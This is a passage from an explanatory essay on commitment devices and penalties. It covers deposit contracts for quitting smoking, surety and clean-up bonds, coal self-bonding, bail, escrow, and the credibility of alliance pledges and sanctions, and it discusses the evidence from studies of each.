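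But too few account holders quit to explain the whole increase. Only 21 of the 83 passed the 12-month test. Even if none of them would have quit without an account, they make up 2.7 percent of the 781 smokers offered one, which is less than the smallest estimated effect. The rest of the increase must be due to chance or to an effect of the offer on people who declined it. The researchers raise the second possibility, since hearing about the account might have prompted some smokers to try quitting on their own.

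Another complication is that smokers may have quit partly because a bank employee came to the door every week, and the trial can't separate this from the effect of the money. It may also matter that Karlan was president of stickK.com, a company that offers commitment contracts online, and that Zinman was on its research advisory board. Both disclosed these roles.

In the CVS trial, about half of those who had quit for six months had no clean test at 12 months. By that measure, smokers offered a deposit were no longer clearly ahead of those who got the usual help, while smokers offered a reward still were. Fewer people sent in samples at 12 months, which may have made relapse look more common than it was. Still, people who keep a promise while their money is at stake may stop keeping it afterward.

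### Penalties that are too small

John let customers set their own penalty, with a minimum of 150 or 250 pesos depending on their savings goal. Eighty percent chose the minimum, and most penalties were about a day's wage. Fifty-five percent of customers defaulted and lost the penalty.

Some of these people may have defaulted because of bad luck, such as an illness or a lost job. John tested this by looking at when they defaulted. Emergencies, which occurred at a rate of about 3 percent a week in her survey, should cause defaults throughout the savings period. But 35 of the 114 customers paid nothing after the opening deposit, and few defaulted after making more than five payments. She concludes that many had probably chosen the wrong contract, possibly because they underestimated how large a penalty they would need.

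John's explanation relies on present bias, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate discomfort and pleasure. Suppose that quitting would cause a smoker $100 worth of discomfort and later bring him $150 worth of benefits. (The numbers are not John's.) While both are still in the future, he expects quitting to leave him $50 better off. But when a craving comes, he gives the later benefits only half their weight. They then feel like $75, less than the $100 of discomfort, so he smokes.

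Losing a deposit also lies in the future, so it too gets half its weight. A deposit of D dollars will make him quit if

0.5 × (150 + D) ≥ 100,

so he has to stake at least $50. Now suppose he thinks he will give later benefits 60 percent of their weight. By his reckoning $17 would be enough, and he stakes $20 to be safe. When the craving comes, quitting feels worth only $85, so he smokes and loses the $20. He would have been better off without the contract.

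If he had been even more confident, and expected to give later benefits 70 percent of their weight, he would have declined the contract, believing he could quit without it.

A smoker who knows himself perfectly may decline too. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that a crisis will make him smoke whatever he has staked. With the $50 deposit he needs, he has a 40 percent chance of gaining $50 and a 60 percent chance of losing $50, so he expects to lose $10 and declines. The smoker who wrongly thinks $20 is enough expects to gain $8, so he signs up, and he will fail.

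Raising the minimum penalty can help or harm a bank's customers. It helps if the new minimum is large enough to make people keep the promise, or if it deters those who would break it from signing up. If it is still too small, people default as before and lose more money. With a minimum of $40, this would happen to the overconfident smoker if he still signed up.

The evidence that larger penalties would have worked is only suggestive, because John didn't vary their size at random. In the Philippine smoking trial, customers who passed the six-month test had about 1,080 pesos in their accounts on average, compared with 277 for those who failed. The larger sums may have helped them quit, but people who had gone back to smoking also had good reason to stop depositing money they expected to lose. John notes that people kept their commitments unusually often in a study by Kaur and colleagues, in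 which the researchers set large stakes and participants chose cautious targets. That fits her explanation, although the cautious targets may have mattered as much as the stakes.

### What accepting a penalty reveals

Economists have often taken demand for commitment as a sign that people understand their own self-control problems, since someone who expected to behave well would have no reason to restrict themselves. Ashraf and colleagues found some support for this. They asked bank clients to choose between a smaller sum now and a larger one in a month, and then between a smaller sum in six months and a larger one in seven. Women who were impatient in the first choice but patient in the second were about 16 percentage points more likely to open a locked account, but there was no clear effect among men.

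John tried to measure self-knowledge separately. She asked people to imagine that they had won ten restaurant dinners to use over two years, then asked how many they would ideally use in the first year and how many they would be tempted to use. A large gap between the two answers suggests that a person knows they are prone to temptation. Among people whose choices about money showed present bias, those with a larger gap were less likely to accept the stricter account. When they did accept, they tended to choose higher penalties and default less. Her model predicts this pattern, although answers about imaginary dinners are a rough guide to how well people understand their saving.

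In *Who Chooses Commitment?* (2022), Carrera, Royer and colleagues let gym members put money at stake on going to the gym more often and, separately, on going less often. About half of those who accepted the first kind of contract also accepted the second. Few people can have needed help with both, so many must have accepted for other reasons, such as confusion about the offer. The contracts for more visits did increase exercise, but information that made members more aware of their self-control problems reduced demand for these contracts.

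Someone relying on a promise should therefore be careful about what they infer from a penalty the promiser chose. A builder who offers to forfeit $2,000 if he is late may sincerely expect to finish on time and still be wrong about how he will act when a better job comes along. The owner can at least ask for a larger penalty. In John's trial nobody could do that, because the people choosing the penalties were the same people who would later be tempted.

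## Bonds and escrow in commercial and regulatory contracts

In commercial contracts, the promiser rarely chooses the penalty. A government that hires a builder, licenses an oil producer or releases a defendant before trial can set the sum the promiser stands to lose. It often also requires a guarantee from a third party, which risks its own money and so has to decide whom to trust.

### How a surety bond works

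With a surety bond, the builder pays a company called a surety to guarantee his promise to the owner, instead of handing $180,000 to an escrow agent. If he fails to finish the house, the owner makes a claim and the surety has to finish the work or compensate the owner, up to the amount of the bond.

Before agreeing to a bond, American sureties ask the contractor for audited accounts, a business plan, a list of completed jobs and letters of recommendation (Calveras, Ganuza and Hauk, 2004, *Wild Bids. Gambling for Resurrection in Procurement Contracts*). The surety then sets a premium as a percentage of the bond, and the most financially secure contractors pay the least. If the contractor defaults, the surety can finish the work itself, choose another contractor, or pay the owner's costs of finishing it.

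The surety then tries to recover its money from the builder. *What New Mexico's Plugging and Abandonment Bonding Proposal Could Mean for Operators*, an article by the insurance broker AssuredPartners, stresses that a surety bond is not insurance, because the promiser must repay whatever the surety pays out. Most sureties also require collateral, typically worth 50 to 100 percent of the bond.

For the promiser, the premium is therefore a sunk cost, the collateral is a reducible cost, and any debt to the surety is a tied-hands cost.

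A surety could issue a $180,000 bond for the builder who has only $120,000. The owner would be sure of compensation, but the builder still couldn't lose more than he owns. If he walked away, the surety might have to cover the other $60,000, so it has a reason to check beforehand whether he is likely to leave and to monitor the work. When a promiser has little to lose, the surety's screening may help the owner more than the penalty does.

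### Bidders with little to lose

Public authorities usually hire the builder who offers the lowest price, and a builder close to bankruptcy has a reason to offer a very low one. Calveras and colleagues report that more than 80,000 American contractors went bankrupt between 1990 and 1997, leaving unfinished projects and liabilities of over $21 billion.

Their model explains why such firms win contracts. As an illustration (the numbers are not theirs), suppose a building will cost $70,000 if the ground is good and $130,000 if it is bad, with equal odds. A builder with plenty of money won't bid less than the average cost of $100,000. A builder with only $10,000 can afford to bid $80,000. If the ground is good, he gains $10,000. If it is bad, he would lose $50,000, but he goes bankrupt and loses only the $10,000 he has.

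In the model, the lowest bidder wins but is paid the second-lowest bid. If the other bidders are solvent, the weak builder gets $100,000. When the ground is bad, he goes bankrupt and the authority has to finish the building. After taking his $10,000, and assuming that delays and lawsuits cost another $20,000, it pays $140,000 in total. Its average cost is $120,000, compared with $100,000 for a solvent builder. More competition can make this worse, because a larger pool of bidders is more likely to include a firm near bankruptcy.

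Now suppose the authority requires a surety bond of $60,000, and the surety could otherwise earn 5 percent on that money. A solvent builder pays a premium of $3,000 and bids $103,000. A builder with no money pays $33,000, because the surety knows there is an even chance that it will have to spend $60,000 finishing his building. If the ground is good, the premium takes his entire profit. He can no longer gain by gambling, so he doesn't bid less than the others.

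When a builder has no money, the surety that issues his bond charges him for the risk he creates and completes the building if he can't. The bond protects the client even though it gives the builder no more reason to avoid default, since he has nothing to lose either way.

American authorities usually require a bond for the full contract price. In the example, this would raise the price to about $105,300 without making completion any more certain, because a $60,000 bond already guarantees it. Calveras and colleagues conclude that full coverage can be excessive. In their simulations, the best bond size rises with uncertainty about costs, the number of bidders and the cost of a bankruptcy, and falls when firms in the industry are wealthier. In their model, it doesn't depend on the expected cost of the building.

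They also compare surety bonds with letters of credit, in which a bank promises to pay a fixed sum if the authority demands it. Banks ask the builder to pledge assets worth the whole sum, so they take no risk and have no reason to screen him. Pledging the assets also leaves him less money to deal with poor ground conditions, which makes bankruptcy more likely. A bond that the builder funds entirely himself could have the same drawback.

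These results come from a theoretical model that optimistically assumes sureties learn exactly how much each builder owns and compete until they make no extra profit. The model also leaves out builders who can afford to finish but would rather take another job.

#### What happened when the government required bonds

Giuffrida and Rovigatti (2022), in *Supplier Selection and Contract Enforcement*, measured the effect of performance bonds, which guarantee that a contractor will complete the work as agreed. They used data on US government procurement from 2005 to 2015. Federal construction contracts need a bond only above a certain value, and the researchers used variation in that threshold that was unrelated to the contractors.

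Performance bonds reduced delays by 10.5 percent and extra costs by 3.7 percent. The government pays for the bonds indirectly, since contractors include the premiums in their prices. After allowing for this, Giuffrida and Rovigatti estimate that bonds saved about 4 percent of the budget for federal construction projects, and 16 percent for mid-size projects.

This is good evidence of causation, because the contractors didn't choose whether to have a bond. The estimate is most informative about contracts near the threshold, and would be less reliable if officials had priced contracts to stay below the cutoff.

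The reason the bonds worked is less clear. A surety might turn away weak contractors (selection) or make the same contractor work more carefully (incentive). Giuffrida and Rovigatti found evidence that sureties both select and monitor contractors, but they call it only suggestive. The distinction may not matter much to the government as long as it hires through sureties, but it would matter to someone who wanted to copy the penalty without the surety, because the benefit might not carry over.

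### Clean-up bonds in Texas

An oil company promises to plug its wells when they stop producing. By then the wells bring in no money, and a company with few assets can go bankrupt and leave the work to the state. A well whose owner has disappeared or can't pay is called an orphan well.

*Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) examines what happened when Texas required every oil and gas producer to have a bond or equivalent security. The legislature passed the law in June 2001, and it took effect in March 2002. Each firm had to comply at its next annual license renewal, so the rule reached all of them within a year. The Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates the industry, had assigned the renewal months, and firms couldn't change them.

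#### Which firms left

The table shows the share of firms that left the industry each year, using figures from Boomhower's online appendix. Years run from March to February, and revenues are in 2010 dollars.

| Annual revenue | Left in 2001 | Left in 2002, as the rule took effect | Left in 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to about $27,000 | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| $27,000 to $86,000 | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
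| $86,000 to $251,000 | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| $251,000 to $1.05 million | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Above $1.05 million | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

Small firms left in large numbers, while the largest were unaffected. The increase in exits lasted only a year, which suggests the rule quickly removed firms that couldn't get a bond or didn't think it was worth the price.

Many of their wells kept producing under new owners. Among the smallest 60 percent of firms, 15.6 percent of leases changed hands while the rule was taking effect, compared with 9.0 percent in the surrounding years. The difference was larger for the best leases, of which 12.8 percent changed hands, compared with 3.9 percent in the surrounding years. Small firms that had to get a bond also cut their output by about 5 percent.

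#### What happened to the environment

After the rule took effect, the number of wells orphaned by firms leaving the industry fell from about 0.08 to about 0.025 per lease they operated, and the total fell from about 16 a month to about 3. Violations of water-protection rules per lease fell by about 23 percent, and blowouts (uncontrolled releases from a well) per active drilling rig fell by about 69 percent.

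The evidence that the rule caused the fall in small firms' output is particularly strong. Firms didn't control their renewal months, so Boomhower could compare, within the same month, firms that already had a bond with firms that didn't yet need one. When he repeated the comparison for other years, renewing a license made no measurable difference.

To estimate the effect on environmental harm, Boomhower had to compare Texas before and after the rule, so something else that changed at the same time could have affected the results. He checked the other regulations that Texas introduced in 2001 and 2002 and found them mostly procedural. He also compared Texas with Louisiana, which had no such change. The effect on orphan wells was almost the same, but the estimated fall in blowouts was 51 percent, compared with 66 percent for Texas alone in the same analysis. The blowout result is the weakest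 of these because he could count blowouts only for the state as a whole and dated the change from June 2001, nine months before any firm had to comply.

The rule clearly worked partly by selection. *Risky business* (2019), the American Economic Association's summary of the study, notes that the small drillers with the worst environmental records left altogether and production shifted to larger firms that followed the rules. Insurers based premiums on a driller's finances and safety record, so a firm with a bad history had to pay more or leave.

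The remaining small firms may also have behaved better because they now had something to lose, but the fall in orphan wells doesn't prove it. Most firms that left because of the rule did so before March 2003, when Boomhower's "after" period for departing firms begins. Those that left later had already managed to get a bond, so they were probably better able to plug their wells.

A regulator can be pleased with this result without knowing how much of it came from better behavior. The result shows that a bond can make promises more reliable by reducing the number of people who can make them. Whether that is harmful depends on who is excluded. Boomhower found a decrease in high-cost production whose harm may have exceeded its benefits, so Texas may not have lost much when those producers quit.

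### Bonds that are too small

Texas improved matters by requiring bonds from everyone, but the bonds were modest. A bill in the state legislature, West's *H.B. No. 2482*, proposed raising one standard amount from $2 to $3 per foot of well depth. At $2, a 5,000-foot well would need a $10,000 bond. According to the Pulitzer Center (2021), Texas estimated that cleaning up the 6,000 wells on its abandoned list would cost $303 million, or about $50,000 each. In 2015, bonds covered only a sixth of the state's clean-up costs.

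Federal bonds were even smaller. GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, calculated that bonds for wells on federal land averaged $2,122 per well in 2018, slightly less than in 2008. Between July 2017 and April 2019, the government identified 89 more wells that it would have to clean up because the bonds were too small.

Suppose plugging a well costs $100,000 and an operator who abandons it is certain to forfeit a $2,122 bond. By the incentive condition, he will plug it only if his reputation or other assets at risk are worth nearly $98,000 per well. A large company with decades of drilling ahead might well have that much to lose, but a small one whose last wells are running dry probably doesn't.

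Until September 2026, New Mexico let companies post bonds of between $10,000 and $25,000 for what could be hundreds of wells on state trust land. KANW's *New Mexico State Land Office finalizes increased bonding requirements* (2026) reports that the state then raised the minimum to $150,000, the first increase in 40 years. The Land Office can ask for more from companies that have failed to deal with spills, though industry groups dispute its authority to do so and it has asked a court to confirm it. KRWG's *Despite new rules, New Mexico's orphaned oil and gas wells multiply* (2026) gives the state's average plugging cost as about $250,000. If that figure is right, even the new minimum wouldn't pay to plug one typical well.

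#### How operators avoid the promise

Texas has required bonds for more than twenty years, yet Oil & Gas Watch's *Texas's orphaned well count continues to grow* (2026) reports that the state had over 12,000 orphan wells in April 2026, 37 percent more than a year earlier. This doesn't contradict Boomhower, who studied the first few years of the rule, but it suggests that small bonds leave much of the problem in place.

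One reason is that current Texas rules let companies postpone plugging wells indefinitely. In the incentive condition, this means an operator's chance of forfeiting his bond for delay is close to zero.

Companies can also sell a well along with the obligation to plug it. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman (2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to pass to low-value firms. These wells produce about as much as before, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. A bond that stays in force after the sale would protect the state only if it were large enough for the new owner, who may have less reputation to lose than the old one.

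#### The federal rules in late 2026

The federal government tried to correct this in April 2024 with a rule that requires a company to post a bond of at least $150,000 for a single lease or $500,000 for all its leases in one state. The previous minimum was $25,000 for a statewide bond and, according to E&E News' *Trump targets Biden's oil well cleanup requirements*, $10,000 for a single lease. The rule also abolished bonds that covered a company's leases nationwide.

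Those higher minimums are still in the regulations as of early October 2026, but many companies don't have to meet them yet. Operators with existing statewide bonds originally had until June 22, 2026, to increase them. The Bureau of Land Management announced a one-year extension in *BLM extends regulatory deadlines for oil and gas leases*, so the deadline for both statewide and single-lease bonds is now June 22, 2027.

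In June 2026 the Bureau of Land Management, which manages oil and gas leases on federal land, proposed restoring the old minimums, and it took comments until August 24. The rollback is still only a proposal, although some news coverage has described it as complete. The Bureau's *Oil and Gas Leasing* (2026) argues that large bonds tie up capital that companies could spend on drilling. It also says the Bureau can still demand more from risky companies when it reviews their bonds, and must do so when more than half of an operator's wells are idle.

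Case-by-case reviews could in principle work better than a high minimum, because a company that will certainly plug its wells doesn't need a large bond. But the Bureau would have to spot a failing company while it could still afford a larger bond. The reviews take place every five years, according to the SBA Office of Advocacy (2026), which represents small businesses within the federal government, and a company can deteriorate much faster than that.

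#### When nobody will guarantee the promise

Small producers say they can't get bonds even at the old amounts. Jean (2026) reports in *Wyoming 'Future-Proofs' Oil And Gas Industry With Nation's First Bonding Pool* that one of them, M&K Oil, tried several times to buy a $25,000 surety bond but found no company willing to sell it one, so it had to deposit $25,000 in cash.

A refusal like this may be a warning about the operator. If plugging the wells would cost far more than $25,000, a surety can expect to lose the whole bond whenever the operator fails, so it will want to bond only operators that are very unlikely to fail. But sureties may also turn away sound companies because small bonds are too much trouble to assess.

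Wyoming has responded by setting up a pool of $45 million in fees that the industry had already paid. Any operator in the state can use it to meet state and federal bonding requirements without tying up its own capital. This could help a sound company that sureties have overlooked, and it gives the state money for clean-up. However, an operator that abandons its wells would mostly be losing other companies' money. Unless the pool charges risky operators more or turns some away, Wyoming would lose both the penalty and the screening that seem to have worked in Texas.

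### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

Coal companies in some states have been able to avoid third-party guarantees. The federal mining law of 1977 requires them to provide security for restoring the land, but it lets states accept a "self-bond" from a company that passes financial tests. The company promises to pay but sets no money aside.

A self-bond adds almost nothing to what the company would lose by breaking its promise, since the company already has a legal duty to restore the land. If the company goes bankrupt, the guarantee becomes one more debt that it may be unable to pay. No independent surety is involved to notice trouble early, so the state has to rely on its own financial tests.

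In 2015, Wyoming decided that Alpha Natural Resources no longer qualified to guarantee about $411 million of its own clean-up, and asked it for other security. Alpha filed for bankruptcy instead, and Wyoming settled for a priority claim of $61 million. Arch Coal and Peabody, which had also guaranteed much of their own clean-up, went bankrupt within the next year.

Arch and Peabody replaced their self-bonds with outside guarantees when they left bankruptcy, so the worst outcome didn't happen. But the states had been relying on promises likely to fail when they were most needed. A company that passes the financial tests for self-bonding probably doesn't need a bond yet, and by the time it fails them, it may no longer be able to buy one.

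### Bail

Bail bonds apply the same arrangement to people. A judge might release a defendant on condition that he forfeits $10,000 if he doesn't return to court. If he doesn't have $10,000, he can pay a commercial bondsman a fee, typically about $1,000, to guarantee it. If the defendant disappears, the bondsman has to pay the court unless he can bring the defendant back in time.

The bondsman's fee is a sunk cost, so the defendant's incentive to appear comes from any collateral he has pledged, any relatives who have agreed to cover the bondsman's losses, and the knowledge that the bondsman will come looking for him.

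Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok (2004), in *The Fugitive*, compared felony defendants released in different ways in large American counties. Defendants on a commercial bond were 28 percent less likely to miss court than similar defendants released only on their promise to return. Among those who missed court, defendants with a bondsman were 53 percent less likely to remain at large for a long time.

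These defendants were not assigned to a type of release at random, so Helland and Tabarrok matched people who had similar recorded characteristics, such as criminal history and charges, but had been released under different conditions. Matching removes differences that appear in the court records, but not those that only the judge or the bondsman knew about.

The remaining bias could go either way. Judges tend not to require bail from people they trust, which would make commercial bonds look less effective than they are. But bondsmen can refuse clients who seem likely to run, and may prefer those whose families will vouch for them, which would make bonds look more effective. The Bureau of Justice Statistics, which collected the data, warned in 2010 that the data couldn't establish whether one type of release worked better than another.

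The comparison also leaves out people who stayed in jail because they couldn't afford a bondsman. Some of them would presumably have come to court without a bond. Bail can therefore select for access to money, as happened with the poor but honest builder.

Another of Helland and Tabarrok's findings suggests why commercial bonds might work. Some courts let defendants deposit a tenth of the bail with the court and return most or all of it if they appear. This should give a defendant a better reason to return than a bondsman's fee, which he has already lost. Yet defendants who paid these deposits appeared only slightly more often than those released on their promise alone. The obvious difference from a commercial bond is that nobody with money at stake had chosen these defendants or would go after them. Defendants who had to deposit the full amount in cash appeared about as often as those with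 a bondsman, but they were caught less often if they fled. A large enough penalty may therefore be as effective as a bondsman at getting defendants to court, but it doesn't help catch those who flee.

In 2018, Philadelphia prosecutors stopped asking for cash bail for many lesser charges. Aurélie Ouss and Megan Stevenson, in *Does Cash Bail Deter Misconduct?* (2023), found that this sharply reduced the use of low cash bail but didn't detectably increase missed court dates or new arrests. Their result is easier to interpret as causal, because the policy changed the conditions of release for defendants who would otherwise have had to pay. But Philadelphia mainly used deposits paid to the court, so the study provides little evidence about bondsmen. The result is consistent with Helland and Tabarrok's finding that small deposits don't accomplish much.

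### Payments held in escrow

Escrow in ordinary trade usually holds the buyer's payment, not a penalty put up by the seller. Suppose a woman buys a camera online for $200 from a stranger, who values it at $150. If she pays first, he gains $150 more by keeping the camera than by sending it. If a third party holds her $200 until the camera arrives, he gains nothing by keeping the camera and $50 by sending it.

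In terms of the incentive condition, this arrangement removes the gain from breach. The seller has to wait for his payment but doesn't have to put up any money in advance, so a seller with no savings and no reputation can use it as easily as a rich one. That makes it attractive where a seller might be tempted to take a payment and disappear, as the insincere builder planned to do with his advance.

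Escrow does less to stop a seller from sending a broken camera than from sending nothing. An escrow agent can easily check whether a parcel has arrived, but not whether its contents match the description. The buyer could also falsely claim that the camera was broken and ask for her money back.

In *Hope or Hype*, Nan Hu and colleagues (2004) asked whether independent escrow services could profit from protecting people in online auctions. They modeled buyers who decide whether to pay for escrow and a service that sets its fee to maximize profit. A higher fee earns more from each customer but drives some customers away.

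In an invented example, a buyer who thinks there is a 2 percent chance of losing her $200 has an expected loss of $4, so she won't pay much more than that for escrow unless she particularly dislikes risk. The service then has to process the payment, check delivery and settle disputes for about $4. As a market becomes more honest, buyers have even less reason to pay for escrow. The study is a model with numerical illustrations, so it doesn't show how much fraud escrow prevented.

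Large platforms avoided this problem by building protection into ordinary payments. Alipay, which Alibaba created for its Chinese marketplace Taobao, held the buyer's money until she confirmed that the goods had arrived. Taobao grew very quickly, but it also charged sellers no listing fees and offered other ways to build trust, so we can't infer from its growth how much escrow contributed.

The evidence is better for guarantees that refund dissatisfied buyers, which are related to escrow but don't necessarily hold the payment. In *Reputation and Regulations*, Xiang Hui and colleagues (2016) studied eBay's introduction of such a guarantee. They found that sellers' quality improved and that low-quality sellers became more likely to leave, so the guarantee seems to have worked through both incentives and selection. They estimated that it raised total welfare by at least 2.9 percent.

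*More Trusting, Less Trust?*, by Hongbin Cai and colleagues (2013), found the opposite on Eachnet, an early Chinese auction site. When the site protected buyers more strongly, buyers rated sellers less favorably and the market grew more slowly. Cai and colleagues argue that protected buyers become less careful, which attracts dishonest sellers. Neither study assigned protection at random, but together they suggest that making buyers feel safe is not enough, and that a guarantee works best if dishonest sellers end up paying for it.

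#### Company acquisitions

The buyer of a company faces a similar problem on a larger scale. The seller promises that the accounts are accurate, that the company has paid its taxes and that nobody is about to sue it. If any of this is false, the buyer may find out only months after paying, so the two sides often leave part of the price in escrow. In American deals for private companies, the escrow has traditionally held about a tenth of the price for 12 to 18 months.

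Unlike the camera buyer's payment, this money works as a bond, which the seller can lose to the buyer if his statements were false. The escrow gives him a reason to disclose problems before the sale, and a seller who knows of a serious problem should be less willing to agree to the escrow. It can't give him a reason to improve the company afterward, because the promise is about facts that already exist.

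Many buyers now rely on insurance for most of this risk, which lets sellers take nearly all their money at once. AIG, a large insurer in this market, reported in 2018 that buyers had made claims on about one in five of its policies. That figure doesn't measure how many sellers were dishonest, because honest sellers make mistakes and not every claim leads to a payment. It also doesn't measure how often buyers collect from escrow. Buyers and sellers who choose insurance may also differ from those who choose escrow, so comparing the two wouldn't show which makes sellers more truthful.

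### Who decides, and what it costs

These arrangements differ a good deal in how easily someone can tell whether the promiser kept his word.

| Arrangement | Who usually decides first | What they have to establish |
|---|---|---|
| Bail bond | The court | Whether the defendant appeared |
| Clean-up bond | The regulator | Whether the operator restored the site |
| Performance bond | The surety | Whether the contractor defaulted |
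| Online escrow | The platform | Whether the goods arrived as described |
| Acquisition escrow | Buyer and seller together, or else a court or arbitrator | Whether the seller's statements were true |

A court can see at once that a defendant is missing, but a surety has to investigate whether the builder defaulted or the owner caused the delay by failing to pay him. The surety also has a financial interest in siding with the builder, because it must pay if the owner is right. If it refuses, the owner may have to sue it, though she asked for a bond partly to avoid a lawsuit.

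The bank that holds the money in an acquisition usually releases it when both sides sign an instruction, or when a court or arbitrator orders it to, without judging for itself who is owed the money. This protects the bank from blame and keeps its fee low, but the parties have to pay for lawyers if they disagree. Meanwhile, neither side can use the money.

Legal costs can decide the outcome of a dispute. If a buyer makes a doubtful claim for $150,000 and the seller would have to spend $200,000 fighting it, the seller may give in even if he told the truth. A buyer with a good claim for $50,000 may drop it for the same reason. Legal costs therefore make the bond less effective in small disputes, whether or not the seller is honest. Platforms keep these costs down by deciding thousands of similar cases under standard rules, and they can tolerate some mistakes over a $200 camera. The buyer and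 seller of a company have more reason to pay for a careful decision, but they may have to wait years for it.

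## Alliances and military threats

A state whose ally deserts it has no effective court to turn to, unlike the buyer and seller of a company in a dispute over money in escrow. Reiter points out that neither the International Court of Justice nor the UN General Assembly has much power, and that vetoes by the five permanent members often deadlock the Security Council. A government will therefore keep a promise to fight only if it still wants to when the time comes, or if the consequences of backing out would be too severe. This makes alliances a useful test, because any effect of those consequences can't be due to a court enforcing the promise.

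After 1945, the United States badly needed other states to believe it. In 1954 its secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which even a minor attack on an American ally could bring general nuclear war. A president who carried out this threat would invite Soviet retaliation, choosing national suicide over the loss of an ally's territory. Schelling was among those who doubted that anyone would believe the threat. He recommended leaving governments as little discretion as possible over whether to carry out their threats.

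### Defense pacts and stationed weapons

*Signaling Alliance Commitments* (Fuhrmann and Sechser, 2014) compares tied hands with sunk costs by looking at two ways a nuclear power can protect an ally. Signing a defense pact ties its hands, because it puts its reputation at risk if it later stays out of a war. Stationing nuclear weapons on the ally's territory is a sunk cost, because it takes money and effort from the start.

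*To help allies, send security guarantees, not nuclear bombs* (2014) summarizes research on nuclear weapons deployed abroad between 1945 and 2000. The researchers searched declassified documents and other historical sources for every publicly known deployment and found 23. They measured deterrence by whether other states attacked the protected country. They report that having a nuclear-armed ally was one of the best protections against attack, and far better than having an ordinary ally. Stationing weapons in the protected country made no detectable difference. Many host countries escaped attack, but so did many countries without such weapons.

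Attacks are rare and there were only 23 deployments, so the data could easily fail to show a moderate benefit. The weapons are also an imperfect example of a sunk cost, because their owner might find it harder to stay out of a war if an invader was about to capture them.

Tied hands cannot fully explain why nuclear-armed allies deter attacks, because an ordinary ally also risks its reputation by deserting. An attacker considers both how likely an ally is to join in and how much damage it could do. Suppose an attacker would gain 10 by seizing a territory. An ordinary ally has a 40 percent chance of joining in and would inflict losses of 20, so the attacker expects to lose 8 and attacks. A nuclear-armed ally has only a 3 percent chance of joining in but would inflict losses of 500, so the attacker expects to lose 15 and does not attack, even though the nuclear-armed ally's promise is much less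 credible.

#### Protection goes to allies in danger

Governments choose which allies receive nuclear weapons, so comparing allies with and without them can hide the weapons' deterrent effect. Suppose that without the weapons, attackers would strike a threatened ally in 4 percent of years and a safer one in 2 percent. If the weapons halve the risk and only threatened allies receive them, attackers will strike both groups in 2 percent of years, and the weapons will seem to have no effect.

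In *Nuclear Strategy, Nonproliferation, and the Causes of Foreign Nuclear Deployments* (2014), Fuhrmann and Sechser found that states sent nuclear weapons abroad mainly to protect allies and to project military power.

A simple comparison of countries with and without defense pacts could understate or overstate how well pacts work. It will understate their effect if endangered countries are the keenest to sign. But a nuclear power may refuse to sign with a country that looks likely to draw it into a war. Ukraine was outside NATO when Russia invaded in 2022, and Reiter (2025), in *Conclusions*, explains its exclusion partly by the members' wish to keep their freedom of action. If the countries most likely to be attacked can't get a pact, the comparison will overstate how well pacts work.

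Signorino and Tarar (2006) modeled the attacker's and the defender's decisions together and also found that alliances and nuclear weapons influence them, along with the balance of forces, arms transfers and trade. Increasing many of these factors could make successful deterrence more likely in some cases and less likely in others. This suggests that an additional commitment does not always add safety.

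### Sanctions that hurt the country imposing them

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, studied promises and threats between countries that were supposed to cooperate on economic sanctions. One country usually takes the lead, while the others would rather keep trading and let the leader bear the cost. The leader can threaten to punish countries that don't join in or promise to reward those that do, but either approach works only if the others believe the leader will follow through.

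Martin argued that other countries are more likely to believe the country leading a sanctions effort when the sanctions hurt its own economy, because its government would face higher audience costs if it backed down. In 99 cases of sanctions since 1945, she found that other countries cooperated more when the leading country adopted costlier measures.

The argument depends on those audience costs, because sanctions cost a government money only while they are in place, and it can save money by lifting them. Domestic pressure may also push it to do so. In 1982, when the United States was trying to stop its European allies from helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline, American firms lobbied against the sanctions and members of Congress introduced bills to end them. Martin takes this as a sign that Congress wouldn't have supported a trade war with the allies.

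Her data measure how costly the leader's strategy was, not how much the government would have suffered by reversing it. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because the margins of error around her model's predictions of how many countries would cooperate were always wide enough to include just one. And a leader may be more willing to choose expensive sanctions when it expects others to join, in which case expected cooperation would explain the cost, not the reverse. The pattern fits the weak claim, but it is a correlation among sanctions that governments chose to impose.

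### Fear of the wrong war

Reiter (2025) argues in *Untied Hands* that governments almost never tie their hands by committing to go to war, even if doing so would make their threats more credible, because they fear having to fight the wrong war.

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a state can protect an ally with a flexible pledge, which leaves a 5 percent risk of attack, or a binding one, which leaves a 2 percent risk. Losing the ally would do the state 100 units of harm. Defending it would mean either a limited war, which would do 50 units of harm, or a nuclear war, which would do 5,000, and the two are equally likely. Under the flexible pledge, the state would fight a limited war but abandon the ally rather than fight a nuclear one. An attack would then do it 75 units of harm on average, so its expected harm is 3.75. Under the binding pledge, the state would have to fight either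 war. An attack would do it 2,525 units of harm on average, so its expected harm is 50.5. The binding pledge is therefore a far worse choice for the state, even though it makes an attack less likely.

If the worse war cost only 200, the binding pledge would reduce the expected loss to 2.5, so the state should make it. Reiter likewise limits his claim to decisions about war and doesn't extend it to, say, constitutions or sentencing rules. A builder who promises to finish a house risks no comparable catastrophe, so he has less reason to insist on a way out.

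Reiter expects governments to prefer sunk costs, which leave them free to stay out of a war, whereas tying hands was the better choice in Fearon's model. But Quek observes that policymakers rarely cite the sunk-cost rationale when they send costly signals, so they may be spending the money for other reasons. If Reiter is right about what governments prefer, and Fuhrmann and Sechser are right about stationed weapons, there is little evidence that the kind of signal governments prefer deters adversaries.

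#### Treaties with a way out

Reiter finds that every alliance treaty since 1945 has wording that lets a member stay out of a war without breaking the treaty. NATO's founding treaty, for example, requires each member to help an ally under attack by taking whatever action that member thinks necessary. Philip Leppo argues in *Abandonment and Entrapment Within Military Alliances* that states try to limit the risk of an ally deserting them or dragging them into a conflict by adjusting how precisely a treaty defines the conditions for going to war.

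Governments have used these ways out. In *The Flexibility of America's Cold War Alliances*, Reiter describes how four American presidents relied on the wording of the Manila Pact, a 1954 treaty covering Southeast Asia, to stay out of conflicts involving Laos, Pakistan and South Vietnam. Lyndon Johnson did this when India and Pakistan fought in 1965.

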